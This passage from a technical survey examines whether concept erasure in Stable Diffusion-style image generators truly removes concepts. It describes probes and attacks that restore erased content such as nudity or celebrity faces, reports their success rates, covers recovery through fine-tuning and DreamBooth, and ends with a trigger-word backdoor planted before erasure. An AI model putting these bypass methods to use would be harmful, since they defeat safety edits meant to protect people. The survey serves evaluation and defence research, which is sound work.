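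UCE changes only the matrices that process the prompt, and ESD trains only the model's prediction when it is given a prompt, so both should lean towards avoidance. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on pictures of the concept, making the model worse at denoising them, and this should destroy the concept. Task Vector fine-tunes a copy of the model on the concept and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Lu and colleagues place Task Vector nearer to destruction, but they don't treat the division between avoidance and destruction as absolute. Task Vector and STEREO, the method that trains against learned embeddings, withstand some probes but not others.

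A model that has only learned to avoid a concept should draw it again when something other than the prompt steers the image toward it.

### The probes

Two of the tests optimise the input, one with textual inversion, the technique behind Concept Inversion, and the other with UnlearnDiffAtk. Both methods were already in use in 2023. The other tests need no specially crafted prompt.

In the inpainting probe, the model receives a real picture of the erased concept with the middle cut out and has to fill the hole. In the completion probe, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model finishes the image.

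Another probe adds noise during generation. At each step, the sampler builds the next latent from its current estimate of the clean picture $\hat z_0$, the predicted noise, and some fresh random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)+\sigma_t\,\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha$ measures how much of the picture, as opposed to noise, is present at that step. With $\sigma_t=0$, the starting noise determines the whole image. The probe raises $\sigma_t$ beyond its usual range, so generation reaches regions it would otherwise miss.

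The final version of the study adds classifier guidance. A small network learns to estimate, from a half-noisy latent, the probability that it contains the concept. At each step, the program nudges the latent in the direction that raises this estimate:

$$z_t\leftarrow z_t+s\,\sigma_t\,\nabla_{z_t}\log p(\text{concept}\mid z_t)$$

This is the most direct test of the two models of erasure because an external classifier restores the term that avoidance suppresses. If the unprompted probability $P(x)$ is intact, the concept should return.

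The last probe tracks what replaces the concept. Lu and colleagues saved each model at several stages of erasure and prompted every version with the concept's name. ESD's images changed abruptly into varied, unrelated ones, whereas gradient ascent and Task Vector degraded the concept gradually.

### How the ranking changes with the probe

With plain prompts, the erased concept appeared in 4.4% of UCE's images and none of STEREO's, so UCE looked almost as thorough. The two methods differed more under the other probes. The table gives the percentage of images showing the erased concept, except in the last row, which measures retention as the percentage of images of unrelated concepts that a classifier still recognised. Lu and colleagues added the classifier-guidance figures in the final version.

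| Probe | UCE | ESD-x | RECE | Task Vector | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 71.2 | 65.9 | 58.2 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 26.8 | 21.0 | 7.2 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Inpainting | 69.1 | 69.1 | 68.2 | 66.8 | 63.8 | 61.7 |
| Completion after 5 steps | 42.7 | 37.8 | 36.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Added noise | 21.9 | 30.7 | 13.0 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
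| Classifier guidance | 45.6 | 47.8 | 33.3 | 30.2 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| Guidance and noise together | 75.6 | 73.3 | 36.7 | 35.1 | 20.3 | 4.1 |
| *Unrelated concepts* | 75.0 | 71.3 | 71.7 | 60.4 | 52.8 | 52.2 |

RECE and gradient ascent both score about 7% under UnlearnDiffAtk, so a developer who ran only that test would have rated them about equally robust. But textual inversion restored the concept in 58.2% of RECE's images and 0.6% of gradient ascent's. Task Vector matches STEREO under textual inversion but is five times as vulnerable to classifier guidance. STEREO is the most resistant to added noise, but its completions showed the concept in 21.2% of cases when the original model ran the first 10 steps instead of the first 5.

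STEREO and gradient ascent resist most probes and also do the most damage to unrelated concepts. That general damage is unlikely to be the only reason they draw the erased concept badly. STEREO's accuracy on unrelated concepts is about 70% of UCE's. A loss on that scale would cut UCE's 71.2% under textual inversion to about 50%, but STEREO's result is 6.3%.

The inpainting figures deserve little weight. They fall within eight points of one another for methods that differ enormously on every other test. The classifier scores the whole picture, including the part outside the mask, and a photograph of a parachute still mostly shows a parachute after its middle is filled in. Scoring the same photographs with the hole left grey would show how much of the 60-odd percent comes from the surroundings.

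The noise probe has a different weakness as a measure of hidden knowledge, since most of its effect on UCE did not require unusual noise. When Lu and colleagues switched from the deterministic sampler to an ordinary random one, which many image programs offer, UCE's rate rose to 16.9%, and the extra noise added only another five percentage points. With the ordinary random sampler, the rate was 20.4% for ESD-x and 13.0% for ESD-u. A developer who tests with only one sampler can therefore miss failures that a user would encounter by changing a setting.

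Lu and colleagues also argue theoretically that added noise has a nonzero chance of recovering the concept. But they assume that some trace of the concept survives, so their argument isn't evidence that one does.

### Starting from a picture

Image-editing software often runs a deterministic sampler in reverse to recover the noise that would have produced a photograph, then generates forwards again with some change. The reverse step is called DDIM inversion. Weng and colleagues included it in M-ErasureBench, whose results for prompts and learned embeddings appeared earlier. They inverted pictures of the same ten classes and checked whether the erased model drew the object again from the resulting noise.

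Running the inversion on the erased model and then generating with an empty prompt brought the object back in 92.9% of images for ESD, 94.9% for UCE and 94.4% for Receler. Receler's adversarial training, which had worked fairly well against learned embeddings, gave almost no protection. The prompt "image" also gave rates above 70% for all three methods. Naming the object lowered the rate, though it stayed above 50%. This fits avoidance well, since an empty prompt contains no name for the model to steer away from.

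They also ran the inversion on the original model and transferred the noise to the erased one. With an empty prompt, the rates were 57.3% for ESD, 79.0% for Receler and 95.2% for UCE. UCE resisted the transferred noise no better than noise from its own inversion, perhaps because its edit barely changes how the model behaves without text.

Weng and colleagues' defence, IRECE, works while the image is forming. At one chosen step, it uses the cross-attention maps for the concept's name to find where the concept is taking shape. These locations form a mask $M$, and fresh noise $\xi$ replaces the latent there:

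$$z_t^*=(1-M)\odot z_t+M\odot\xi$$

Generation then continues, and the model fills the gap with something else. In the hardest setting, with an empty prompt and inversion on the erased model, the object still appeared in 35.1% of images for ESD, 42.2% for Receler and 54.4% for UCE, which are drops of between 40 and 58 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a smaller figure of "up to 40%".

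IRECE intervenes during sampling, so someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out. It makes most sense for an online editing service that accepts users' pictures. The version for transferred noise takes its attention maps from the original model, so the operator has to keep an unerased copy.

### TINA+ and the untrained network

In *TINA+*, Xiang and colleagues make the inversion itself more accurate. Deterministic sampling links neighbouring latents by an exact relation,

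$$z_t=a_t\,z_{t-1}+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$$

where the noise schedule fixes $a_t$ and $b_t$. Going backwards from $z_{t-1}$ to $z_t$ would require the noise prediction at $z_t$, which the program doesn't yet know. Ordinary inversion uses the prediction at $z_{t-1}$ instead, and without a prompt to guide it the small errors add up. TINA+ starts from that guess and adjusts $z_t$ until both sides of the equation agree. It always uses the empty prompt, so the defences around the text never come into play.

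The table compares its success rates, in percent, with those of UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Erased concept | Erasure method | UnlearnDiffAtk | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | ESD | 76.1 | 86.4 |
| | AdvUnlearn | 23.2 | 92.4 |
| | SalUn | 13.4 | 73.7 |
| | STEREO | 25.4 | 97.5 |
| Van Gogh's style | ESD | 32 | 60 |
| | AdvUnlearn | 2 | 68 |
| | STEREO | 0 | 46 |
| Church | ESD | 66 | 90 |
| | STEREO | 10 | 78 |
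| Taylor Swift | ESD | 98 | 96 |
| | STEREO | 0 | 94 |

The AdvUnlearn result is expected because the method edits only the text encoder, so a test that bypasses the text is essentially a test of the original denoiser. The STEREO result is more striking. STEREO changes the denoiser and had stopped every text attack on the three celebrities in the study, yet TINA+ restored Elon Musk in 46% of cases and Adam Lambert in 64%.

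TINA+ is of little use as a practical attack because it needs a picture that already shows the concept, and its output is close to a copy of that picture. It is more interesting as a way researchers might learn about the model, but Xiang and colleagues ran into the problem mentioned earlier when the search also succeeded on an untrained network.

Their remedy rests on how the size of a latent should change as noise replaces the picture. If the clean latent $z_0$ has $D$ numbers, the expected squared length at step $t$ is

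$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z_t\|^2=\bar\alpha_t\,\|z_0\|^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)\,D$$

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has $D=16{,}384$. If a picture's latent has a squared length of 10,000, the expected squared length when $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$ is 13,192. During inversion on the ordinary model, the squared length followed the expected values fairly closely. On the untrained network, it shrank when it should have grown. TINA+ therefore adds a penalty whenever the length falls far below the expected value. With the penalty, the untrained network's reconstructions became much worse. None of the paper's three Taylor Swift examples passed the face detector.

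This rules out one source of misleading results, but an untrained network is a weak control because, unlike an erased model, it cannot draw anything. A latent of the right length can also still carry a lot of information about the target in its direction. People routinely use inversion to edit their own photographs, with faces that the model never saw in training, so a model can reconstruct a particular subject well without having learned it. A stricter control would be a model that draws well but never learned the concept, like the one that Pham and colleagues trained on handwritten digits without zeros.

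### Does a probe find the concept or bring it along?

The same doubt applies to every probe that gives the model more than a prompt, and how serious it is depends on how much the tester supplies.

| Probe | What the tester supplies | A control for it |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | Only the concept's name | An ordinary sampler with the same number of tries |
| Learned embedding | 768 numbers fitted to example pictures | The same search on a model that never learned the concept |
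| Classifier guidance | A classifier that knows the concept | The same guidance on a model that never learned it |
| Completion | The original model's first steps | The same start, completed by a model that never learned it |
| Inpainting | Real surroundings of the concept | The same picture with the hole left blank |
| Inverted noise | 16,384 numbers fitted to one picture | An untrained network or, better, a trained one that never learned the concept |

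The completion probe shows the problem most clearly. STEREO's rate was 3.2% when the original model did 5 steps and 21.2% when it did 10. The erased model was the same both times, so at least part of the increase must come from what the original model supplied.

Comparing the methods is still informative. Given the same five steps, the concept appeared in 1.1% of images with gradient ascent and 42.7% with UCE, so those steps alone do not determine what the final image shows. Likewise, the classifier restored the concept in 3.7% of images with gradient ascent and 45.6% with UCE. These gaps would not be so large if an outside signal could produce the concept in any model, even allowing for gradient ascent's poorer image quality.

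In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested for erased concepts with SAE-Audit, a controlled probe that changes the denoiser's internal activity but not the prompt or the weights. They first gave the original model pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as a cat and a dog in the same street. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find which of a layer's features responded to the difference and how much those responses had weakened after erasure. The probe combines the original model's average response on the most weakened features into one direction and adds it to the erased model's activity. They used the same direction for every prompt and seed, and tested it on scenes that they had not used to construct it.

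The main controls add a random set of features, or the direction for a different concept, at the same overall strength. The table gives the average percentage of images where a detector found the erased concept, across 67 combinations of concept and erasure method. The tests included only cases where the erased model had suppressed the concept, so the rate without intervention is zero.

| Intervention | All | Objects | Styles | Characters and logos | Nudity |
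|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction from weakened features | 40 | 68 | 24 | 17 | 66 |
| Average difference, without selecting features | 20 | 20 | 37 | 4 | 18 |
| Another concept's direction | 4 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Random features | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Noise-based probe, one try | 4 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 9 |

Neither disturbing the model nor pushing it towards an arbitrary concept is therefore enough to bring the erased concept back. The last row checks the noise probe, for which Lu and colleagues had searched over several noise levels. With a single try per image, and starting only from images where erasure had worked, the probe rarely recovered anything.

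Shi and colleagues call the results in this table exploratory because they made some of their choices after seeing test results. They then fixed the procedure and ran a new test on cats erased with UCE. The direction restored a cat in 7 of 48 images and the random control in none. If the two were equally effective, there would be a 1 in 128 chance that all seven successes came from the direction, so the effect is probably real. But the success rate was 15%, compared with 76% in the best exploratory result for the same combination.

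Detectors can also register a concept from fragments, such as cat fur with no cat. Three people judged a sample of images, and 10 of 20 from the probe showed a recognisable cat in the prompted scene, compared with 1 of 20 from the control.

Even these controls don't fully settle the question, because the added direction comes from the original model and can produce the concept when the prompt doesn't mention it. Shi and colleagues so conclude that the erased model still responds to the direction, but leave open how much of the concept it has retained. The probe adds the same direction at every position in the image, so the direction carries no outline or pose. When a whole cat appears in the right scene, its shape must have come from the erased model, which suggests that the model has retained some of the concept.

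The evidence that erased concepts survive is therefore strongest for UCE and ESD. A random sampler recovers some of their erased concepts from the name alone, and a small learned embedding recovers many more. For STEREO, the high recovery rates come from probes that supply a lot of information, such as a picture's inverted noise. In Lu and colleagues' tests, added noise and learned embeddings restored the concept in at most 6.3% of STEREO's images, although in the *TINA+* study a learned embedding restored nudity in 16.9% of cases.

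### Erasing the visual route as well

Two methods from October 2026 try to remove what these probes find. *VisualErase*, by Xiang and colleagues, trains on pairs of pictures. One picture shows the concept, and the other is edited to show the same scene without it. The edits make a Van Gogh painting look realistic, give a singer a different face, or put clothing on a nude figure.

The training target follows from a little algebra. If the noisy latent is $z_t=\alpha_t z^{\mathrm{src}}+\sigma_t\epsilon$, a noise prediction $\hat\epsilon$ implies that the clean picture is $(z_t-\sigma_t\hat\epsilon)/\alpha_t$. Setting this equal to the counterpart's latent $z^{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives

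$$\hat\epsilon=\frac{z_t-\alpha_t z^{\mathrm{ref}}}{\sigma_t}$$

Suppose a value is 1 in the source and 0 in the counterpart, with $\alpha_t=0.8$, $\sigma_t=0.6$ and noise of 0.5. The noisy value is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. An ordinary model should predict the noise, 0.5, which recovers the source value of 1. *VisualErase* trains the model to predict 1.1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.83 instead, which gives the counterpart's value of 0. In effect, the model learns to treat the concept as noise and remove it. It learns this with the original prompt and with an empty one, and a separate loss keeps its predictions for the counterparts unchanged.

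For Van Gogh's style, all seven attacks in the study had a success rate of 0%, including TINA+, which had reached 76% on the unedited model. General quality stayed close to the original, with an FID of 14.7, compared with 14.0 for the original and 15.8 for STEREO. The highest success rate of any attack was 8% for Taylor Swift and 0.1% for nudity.

These results show that TINA+ does not succeed against every model that still draws well. They don't show how TINA+ would perform on a model that had never learned Van Gogh, because *VisualErase* specifically trains the model to repaint such pictures. The test is also close to the training, since TINA+ checks the same prompt-free denoising that the new loss trains, and Xiang led both papers.

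Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, build an audit into the erasure procedure. They argue that earlier methods edit too little of the network. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the cross-attention matrices that read the text hold 2.23% of the denoiser's weights. Their method, AVCE, starts by searching for embeddings that act like the concept but lie far from its name, and condenses them into a single "anchor". It rewrites the cross-attention matrices at that anchor with a formula similar to UCE's. It then turns to self-attention, which never sees the text directly, and shrinks each matrix along the directions that carry the concept's appearance:

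$$W^{\mathrm{new}}=W\,(I+\kappa\Sigma)^{-1}$$

$\Sigma$ summarises the activity at the places where the concept was forming, and $\kappa$ sets the strength. Along a direction where $\kappa\Sigma$ equals 3, the response falls to a quarter of its original value. The response along directions orthogonal to the concept does not change. A final round of training alternates between the two kinds of layer, checking each separately for traces of the concept.

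The audit that scores the result resembles the completion probe. It inserts a half-noisy latent containing the concept and measures how confidently a classifier detects the concept in the finished image. When ten objects were erased together from SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, AVCE's confidence score was 0.18, compared with 0.62 for STEREO, the lowest-scoring older method. Prompt attacks succeeded in 14.5% to 17.2% of attempts against AVCE and 68.2% to 80.4% against STEREO.

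The comparison is less informative than it looks because the six older methods with audit scores had barely erased the ten objects. Plain prompts still produced them in 64% to 78% of images, compared with 87% for the unedited model and 8% for AVCE. An audit can't show that a concept remains hidden in a model if plain prompts still produce it. UCE and RECE did suppress the objects, but their models collapsed and Deng and colleagues left them out of the audit. The experiment does show that AVCE erases ten objects at once far better than its rivals, with some loss of image quality (an FID of 14.9, compared with 11.9 for the unedited model). Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on a single auditing protocol.

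### Reading the target from the edit

Editing weights also leaves evidence of what the developer wanted to remove. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* introduces TRACER, a program that compares an edited model with its public original to identify which concepts the developer erased and how many. It needs both sets of weights and a list of candidate words, but it doesn't generate images or require knowledge of the erasure method.

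The simple UCE edit from earlier shows why this is possible. It redirects one name $c$ to a harmless output $v^*$ by adding a correction, $\Delta W$, to the old matrix. Multiplying that correction by its own transpose gives

$$\Delta W^{\top}\Delta W=\frac{\|v^*-W^{\mathrm{old}}c\|^2}{\|c\|^4}\;c\,c^{\top}$$

The only direction left in this matrix is $c$, the embedding of the erased name. TRACER scores a candidate word by the share of the change that lies along the word's embedding. In this simple case, the score is the square of the cosine between that embedding and $c$. The erased name scores 1, and a word whose embedding has a cosine of 0.6 with $c$ scores 0.36.

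Real edits are more complicated because they involve many layers and lists of protected words. TRACER combines the changes across layers and discounts the directions that most words share. It then picks the best candidate, finds the word that accounts for most of what remains, and repeats. It returns the words chosen before its confidence drops sharply. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* reports that this takes seconds for image and video generators, between 133 and 137,000 times faster than the alternatives tested.

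TRACER can identify the erased concept by name, but it does not test whether the edited model can still draw it. If a developer removes people's faces because they asked for privacy, TRACER can reveal who asked by comparing the edited model with the original. Anyone with the original weights could already make pictures of those people, but would not have known that they had asked to be removed. Keeping the original weights private prevents both this comparison and use of the unedited model.

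## Erased concepts that return after harmless fine-tuning

The tests described so far do not change the model's weights after erasure. Several studies have found that further training can bring back an erased concept even when none of the new training images show it.

### The concept resurgence experiments

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) named this effect "concept resurgence" in *Unstable Unlearning*. They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned the resulting model on images that excluded those concepts, and checked whether the concepts had returned.

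They tested seven erasure methods. ESD, UCE, SalUn and ScissorHands were described earlier. MACE first edits the cross-attention matrices so that the other words in a prompt stop carrying information about the concept, then trains low-rank adapters to suppress the attention that remains. SDD trains the model to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt, and EraseDiff pursues a similar goal by solving two nested optimisation problems.

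The researchers tested four tasks. In the first, they erased 100 celebrities at once and then trained the model on 250 pictures of ten other celebrities. In the second, they erased Iron Man and trained on other fictional characters. In the third, they erased automobiles, ships and birds and trained on 40 pictures of things such as trout, roses and lobsters. In the fourth, they erased hate, harassment, violence and self-harm and trained on material from I2P prompts for which the Q16 classifier had flagged none of ten sample images.

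For six of the methods, Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. LoRA did not bring back concepts erased with UCE, so the researchers retrained all of the UCE model's weights instead. They scored the four tasks with a celebrity detector, a vision-language model, CLIP and Q16. The table gives the share of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 that showed the erased concept, before and after fine-tuning.

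| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.144 → 0.950 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.192 → 0.990 | 0.547 → 0.840 |
| SDD | 0.556 → 0.965 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.000 → 0.355 | – |
| EraseDiff | 0.000 → 0.693 | 0.000 → 0.367 | 0.002 → 0.995 | 0.317 → 0.876 |
| ScissorHands | 0.075 → 0.893 | 0.000 → 0.133 | 0.399 → 0.999 | 0.403 → 0.848 |
| SalUn | 0.363 → 0.939 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.831 → 0.913 | 0.840 → 0.872 |
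| MACE | 0.042 → 0.391 | 0.100 → 0.267 | 0.045 → 0.033 | 0.275 → 0.319 |
| UCE | 0.001 → 0.004 | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.023 → 0.030 | 0.649 → 0.670 |

(SDD has no score for unsafe content because the erasure left a model that could not draw anything.)

The unedited model generates recognisable images of these celebrities more than 90% of the time, so fine-tuning undid ESD's erasure almost completely. EraseDiff had removed the three kinds of object as thoroughly as UCE, but after fine-tuning on 40 unrelated pictures, its model generated them in nearly every image.

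Some of the rows are weak evidence about resurgence because the initial erasure had failed. SalUn still drew the erased objects in 83% of images before any fine-tuning. UCE's score on unsafe content stayed stable, but it started at 0.649 on a test that used only prompts for which Q16 had flagged at least 70% of sample images, so UCE had removed little that could return. The Iron Man scores are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each score comes from about thirty images and that ESD's rise from 0 to 0.100 represents three images.

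MACE's resurgence is clear only on the celebrity task, though Suriyakumar and colleagues describe it as modest on all four tasks. Its score fell slightly on objects, and its rise on unsafe content is smaller than the reported margins of error.

The results for Stable Diffusion 2.1 cover ESD, SDD and UCE but not the object task. After fine-tuning, ESD's scores rose from 0.291 to 0.929 on celebrities and from 0.155 to 0.780 on unsafe content. UCE's scores rose less, from 0.002 to 0.004 on celebrities and from 0.652 to 0.715 on unsafe content. Iron Man did not return after erasure with ESD.

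### How little training it takes

Suriyakumar and colleagues erased ten celebrities from a model with MACE, then varied the number of fine-tuning pictures and steps to see how much training would bring them back. The detector recognised the erased celebrities in 16% of generated images after 1,000 steps on 50 pictures, and in 12% after 20 steps on 250 pictures. More pictures and more steps both raised the rate. Fine-tuning on a small collection for a few minutes can therefore be enough to bring back erased concepts.

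Erasing more concepts at once made resurgence much worse for ESD but had no visible effect on the other six methods.

In a few cases, fine-tuned models drew an erased object when the prompt was for something else. For example, one model with automobiles erased drew a car when asked for an airplane. Suriyakumar and colleagues call this incidental resurgence and measured it over 2,000 prompts for objects the model was supposed to keep. SDD had the highest rate, at 0.77%, or about 15 prompts. UCE and MACE stayed at or below 0.4%, and SalUn, ScissorHands and EraseDiff had no cases. Rates this low could partly reflect classification errors.

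### Retained or relearned?

After fine-tuning on pictures of ten other people, the ESD model drew the hundred erased celebrities well enough for the detector to name them 95% of the time. The model is unlikely to have relearned these faces, because the fine-tuning pictures contain no information about what the celebrities look like, so the faces must have been stored in the weights throughout.

The fine-tuning captions and the test prompts share phrasing, such as a request for a portrait of a named person. Training on ten names may therefore reteach the model the general rule that a name in such a request calls for a specific face, and the model could then produce the erased faces it had retained. This would also fit the finding that ESD became more vulnerable as more celebrities were erased, if erasing a hundred names teaches the model to ignore names in general.

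The argument is weaker for unsafe content. Violence can't be defined as precisely as a particular person can, and the only safeguard against violent images in the training set was Q16, which misses many of them.

UCE's resistance needs a separate explanation, since learned embeddings recover its erased concepts easily. Suriyakumar and colleagues conjecture that it holds up because it sends each name directly to a broader concept, such as "a person". The algebra of cross-attention points the same way. Fine-tuning on prompts with embeddings $c_j$ changes a matrix $W$ by a sum of terms of the form $g_jc_j^{\top}$, where $g_j$ depends on the training loss. The effect on an erased name $c$ is

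$$\Delta W\,c=\sum_j g_j\,(c_j^{\top}c)$$

Training on other names can therefore change the erased name's output only through what their embeddings share. UCE's preserve list keeps the outputs for other names fixed, which pushes the edit into what is distinctive about each erased name, where training on other people has little effect. If this is right, UCE's erasure survives fine-tuning because it changes very little besides the response to particular names, which is also why it fails against learned embeddings.

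### The linear model

Suriyakumar and colleagues also analyse resurgence mathematically, in a model simple enough for proofs. They replace the denoiser with a single matrix $W$ that predicts the noise in an input $x_t$ as $Wx_t$. The input is a mixture of a clean picture $x_0$ and random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The erased concept occupies a subspace $\mathcal C$, meaning a set of directions in the space of pictures. If $P_{\mathcal C}$ is the projection onto those directions, perfect erasure means $P_{\mathcal C}W=0$, so that the model outputs nothing there. The fine-tuning gradients span another subspace, $\mathcal S$, and the *leakage* measures how far the two overlap:

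$$\gamma=\lambda_{\min}(P_{\mathcal S}P_{\mathcal C}P_{\mathcal S})$$

The first result puts a floor under the part of the fine-tuning gradient that points into the erased subspace:

$$\|P_{\mathcal C}\nabla_W\mathcal L_t\|_F\ \ge\ 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

The second does the same for the resulting change in the weights. It depends on $\lambda$, the largest variance of the fine-tuning data in any erased direction:

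$$\|P_{\mathcal C}\Delta W\|_F\ \ge\ \frac{2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}}{\alpha_t\lambda+(1-\alpha_t)}$$

With $\alpha_t=0.5$ and a leakage of 0.04, the gradient bound is 2 × √0.5 × 0.2 ≈ 0.28. If the variance is 1, the denominator of the second bound is 1, and the update is also at least 0.28. If the variance is 0.1, the denominator falls to 0.55 and the bound rises to 0.51. Low variance makes the loss flatter in that direction, so the same slope leads to a longer step before the loss stops falling. (The proof in the paper's appendix supports only half of the stated update bound, or 0.14 and 0.26 in this example, and it applies to the best single step along the gradient.)

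Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that some resurgence is inevitable whenever the fine-tuning subspace overlaps the erased subspace at all, but their bounds cover a narrower case. Leakage is a smallest eigenvalue, so it reflects the fine-tuning direction that overlaps the erased subspace least. If the concept occupies one direction, and fine-tuning covers that direction plus one orthogonal to it, then the leakage and both bounds are zero even though the fine-tuning subspace contains the whole concept. This happens whenever fine-tuning covers more directions than the concept does, as is normal for a varied set of images.

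The linear model is simple enough to compute the gradient exactly, and the answer does not involve the overlap. If $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of the noisy inputs, the gradient is $2(W\Sigma_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,I)$. Setting $P_{\mathcal C}W=0$ leaves

$$P_{\mathcal C}\nabla_W\mathcal L_t=-2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_{\mathcal C}$$

whatever pictures the fine-tuning uses. Random noise lies in every direction, so a model that outputs nothing in $\mathcal C$ always gets the noise there wrong, and training always corrects it. But this correction need not restore the concept. If the new pictures contain nothing in the erased directions, the best prediction is that everything found there is noise, and the sampler then removes it.

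The linear model explains why fine-tuning disturbs the erased directions, but not how a face missing from the data comes back. A large network can apparently store the face in a second place, which a single matrix cannot do. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not extend to nonlinear models.

Two other explanations concern the state in which erasure training leaves the model. In *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that most erasure losses never settle at a minimum and that the retention term keeps the weights close to their original values, so ordinary training on other images moves them back. In *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) suggest that an erased model is in a narrow safe region, where a small change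 in the weights can restore a lot of harmful behaviour. Both explanations attribute the weakness to the erasure itself, so they predict that many kinds of later training would expose it.

### Other harmless training data

Other groups have found the same effect with different data. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) reports that suppressed content can reappear after training on benign datasets, and points out that this affects companies that fine-tune models for customers without releasing the weights. Such a company can test each model again before deploying it, whereas a developer who publishes weights can't test the versions that other people fine-tune.

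George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, fine-tuned erased models on ten concepts, one after another. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used the same kind of sequence, starting with the concepts closest in meaning to the erased one. They counted a concept as revived when a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of images and the CLIP score had nearly returned to the original model's.

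| Erasure method | Van Gogh's style | Golf ball |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | Revived at stage 6 | Revived at stage 1 |
| ESD-x | Did not revive | Revived at stage 4 |
| UCE | Did not revive | Never erased (80% before fine-tuning) |
| Receler | Did not revive | Did not revive |

An ESD-u model that had erased golf balls generated them again after fine-tuning on only 50 images. The fine-tuning data started with the concepts nearest to the erased one, so an early return shows the effect of training on similar concepts rather than unrelated ones. Aladawi and colleagues suggest that ESD-u is more fragile than ESD-x because ordinary fine-tuning changes the same weights that ESD-u changed.

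Li, Gu and colleagues used sexual prompts from I2P to test nudity removal. Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity in 36.0% of images. ESD reduced this to 6.8%, but the rate rose to 16.6% after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ and 22.1% after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, both harmless datasets. AdvUnlearn's rate rose from 1.8% to 10.4% with DreamBench++, still below ESD's, and to 29.8% with DiffusionDB, above ESD's. DiffusionDB contains pictures that users made with Stable Diffusion, so training on them may move an erased model back towards its original behaviour. Aladawi and colleagues avoided this problem by generating their pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.

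The type of fine-tuning also matters. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, compared safety methods before and after harmless training and found that LoRA preserved safety better than full fine-tuning for most of the robust ones. Methods that were weak at the start failed either way. Their benchmark combines safety, prompt adherence, image quality and robustness into one score, with robustness defined as

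$$R=\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the rise in harmful output after fine-tuning. If $\Delta$ is in percentage points, as the formula for safety implies, a model that does not change at all scores 0.5, and a rise of five points brings the score down to 0.007. The overall score is a harmonic mean, which a single very low component drags down, so it could not exceed 0.03 for that model however good its pictures were. The four separate scores are more useful to a developer than the total.

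### Training on the erased concept itself

The experiments above exclude the concept from the training data. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) included it to test how quickly a model regains a concept when someone tries to restore it.

One of their two attacks uses DreamBooth, a technique that teaches a generator a particular subject from a few pictures, here pictures of the erased concept. The other reverses ESD's loss. It picks a broader concept $c^*$, such as a building for a church, and trains the model towards

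$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c^*,t)+\gamma\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t)\big]$$

where $\gamma$ is now the strength of the push and $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. ESD subtracts the difference in brackets, and the attack adds it.

The attacks targeted ten object classes. The table gives the average percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the object. The unedited model scored 74.9%.

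| Erasure method | After erasure | Reversed ESD | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.5 | 76.7 | 47.0 |
| UCE | 11.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |

(The paper's text gives 59.03% for the reversed attack on UCE, but the ten results in its table average 48.8%.)

Each attack on the cassette player, one of the objects, took less than seven minutes on a consumer graphics card. The attacks reversed erasure by both UCE and ESD, although harmless fine-tuning had barely affected UCE.

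Liu and Zhang infer that both methods suppress concepts without removing them. Their results fit that view but are weaker evidence for it than the resurgence experiments. DreamBooth is designed to add new concepts to a model, so restoring an erased concept with it does not show that the model had retained any of that concept.

Another problem with the reversed loss is that the paper gives the erased model's weights as $\theta'$ but computes the target with $\theta$. If $\theta$ is the original model, the attack copies the concept back from a model that still has it. That reading seems likely, because an ESD model's prompted prediction points away from the concept, so amplifying its difference from the unprompted prediction would strengthen the erasure.

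The practical result stands whichever reading is right. Anyone with the weights, a few pictures and several minutes can undo either erasure.

### Backdoors planted before the erasure

Before a developer erases a concept, an attacker can also plant a way to bring it back. In *Erased but Not Forgotten*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who ties a meaningless trigger word to a concept that developers are likely to remove. A well-meaning developer later downloads the model, erases the concept by name and releases the result. If the link survives, anyone who knows the trigger can still generate the concept.

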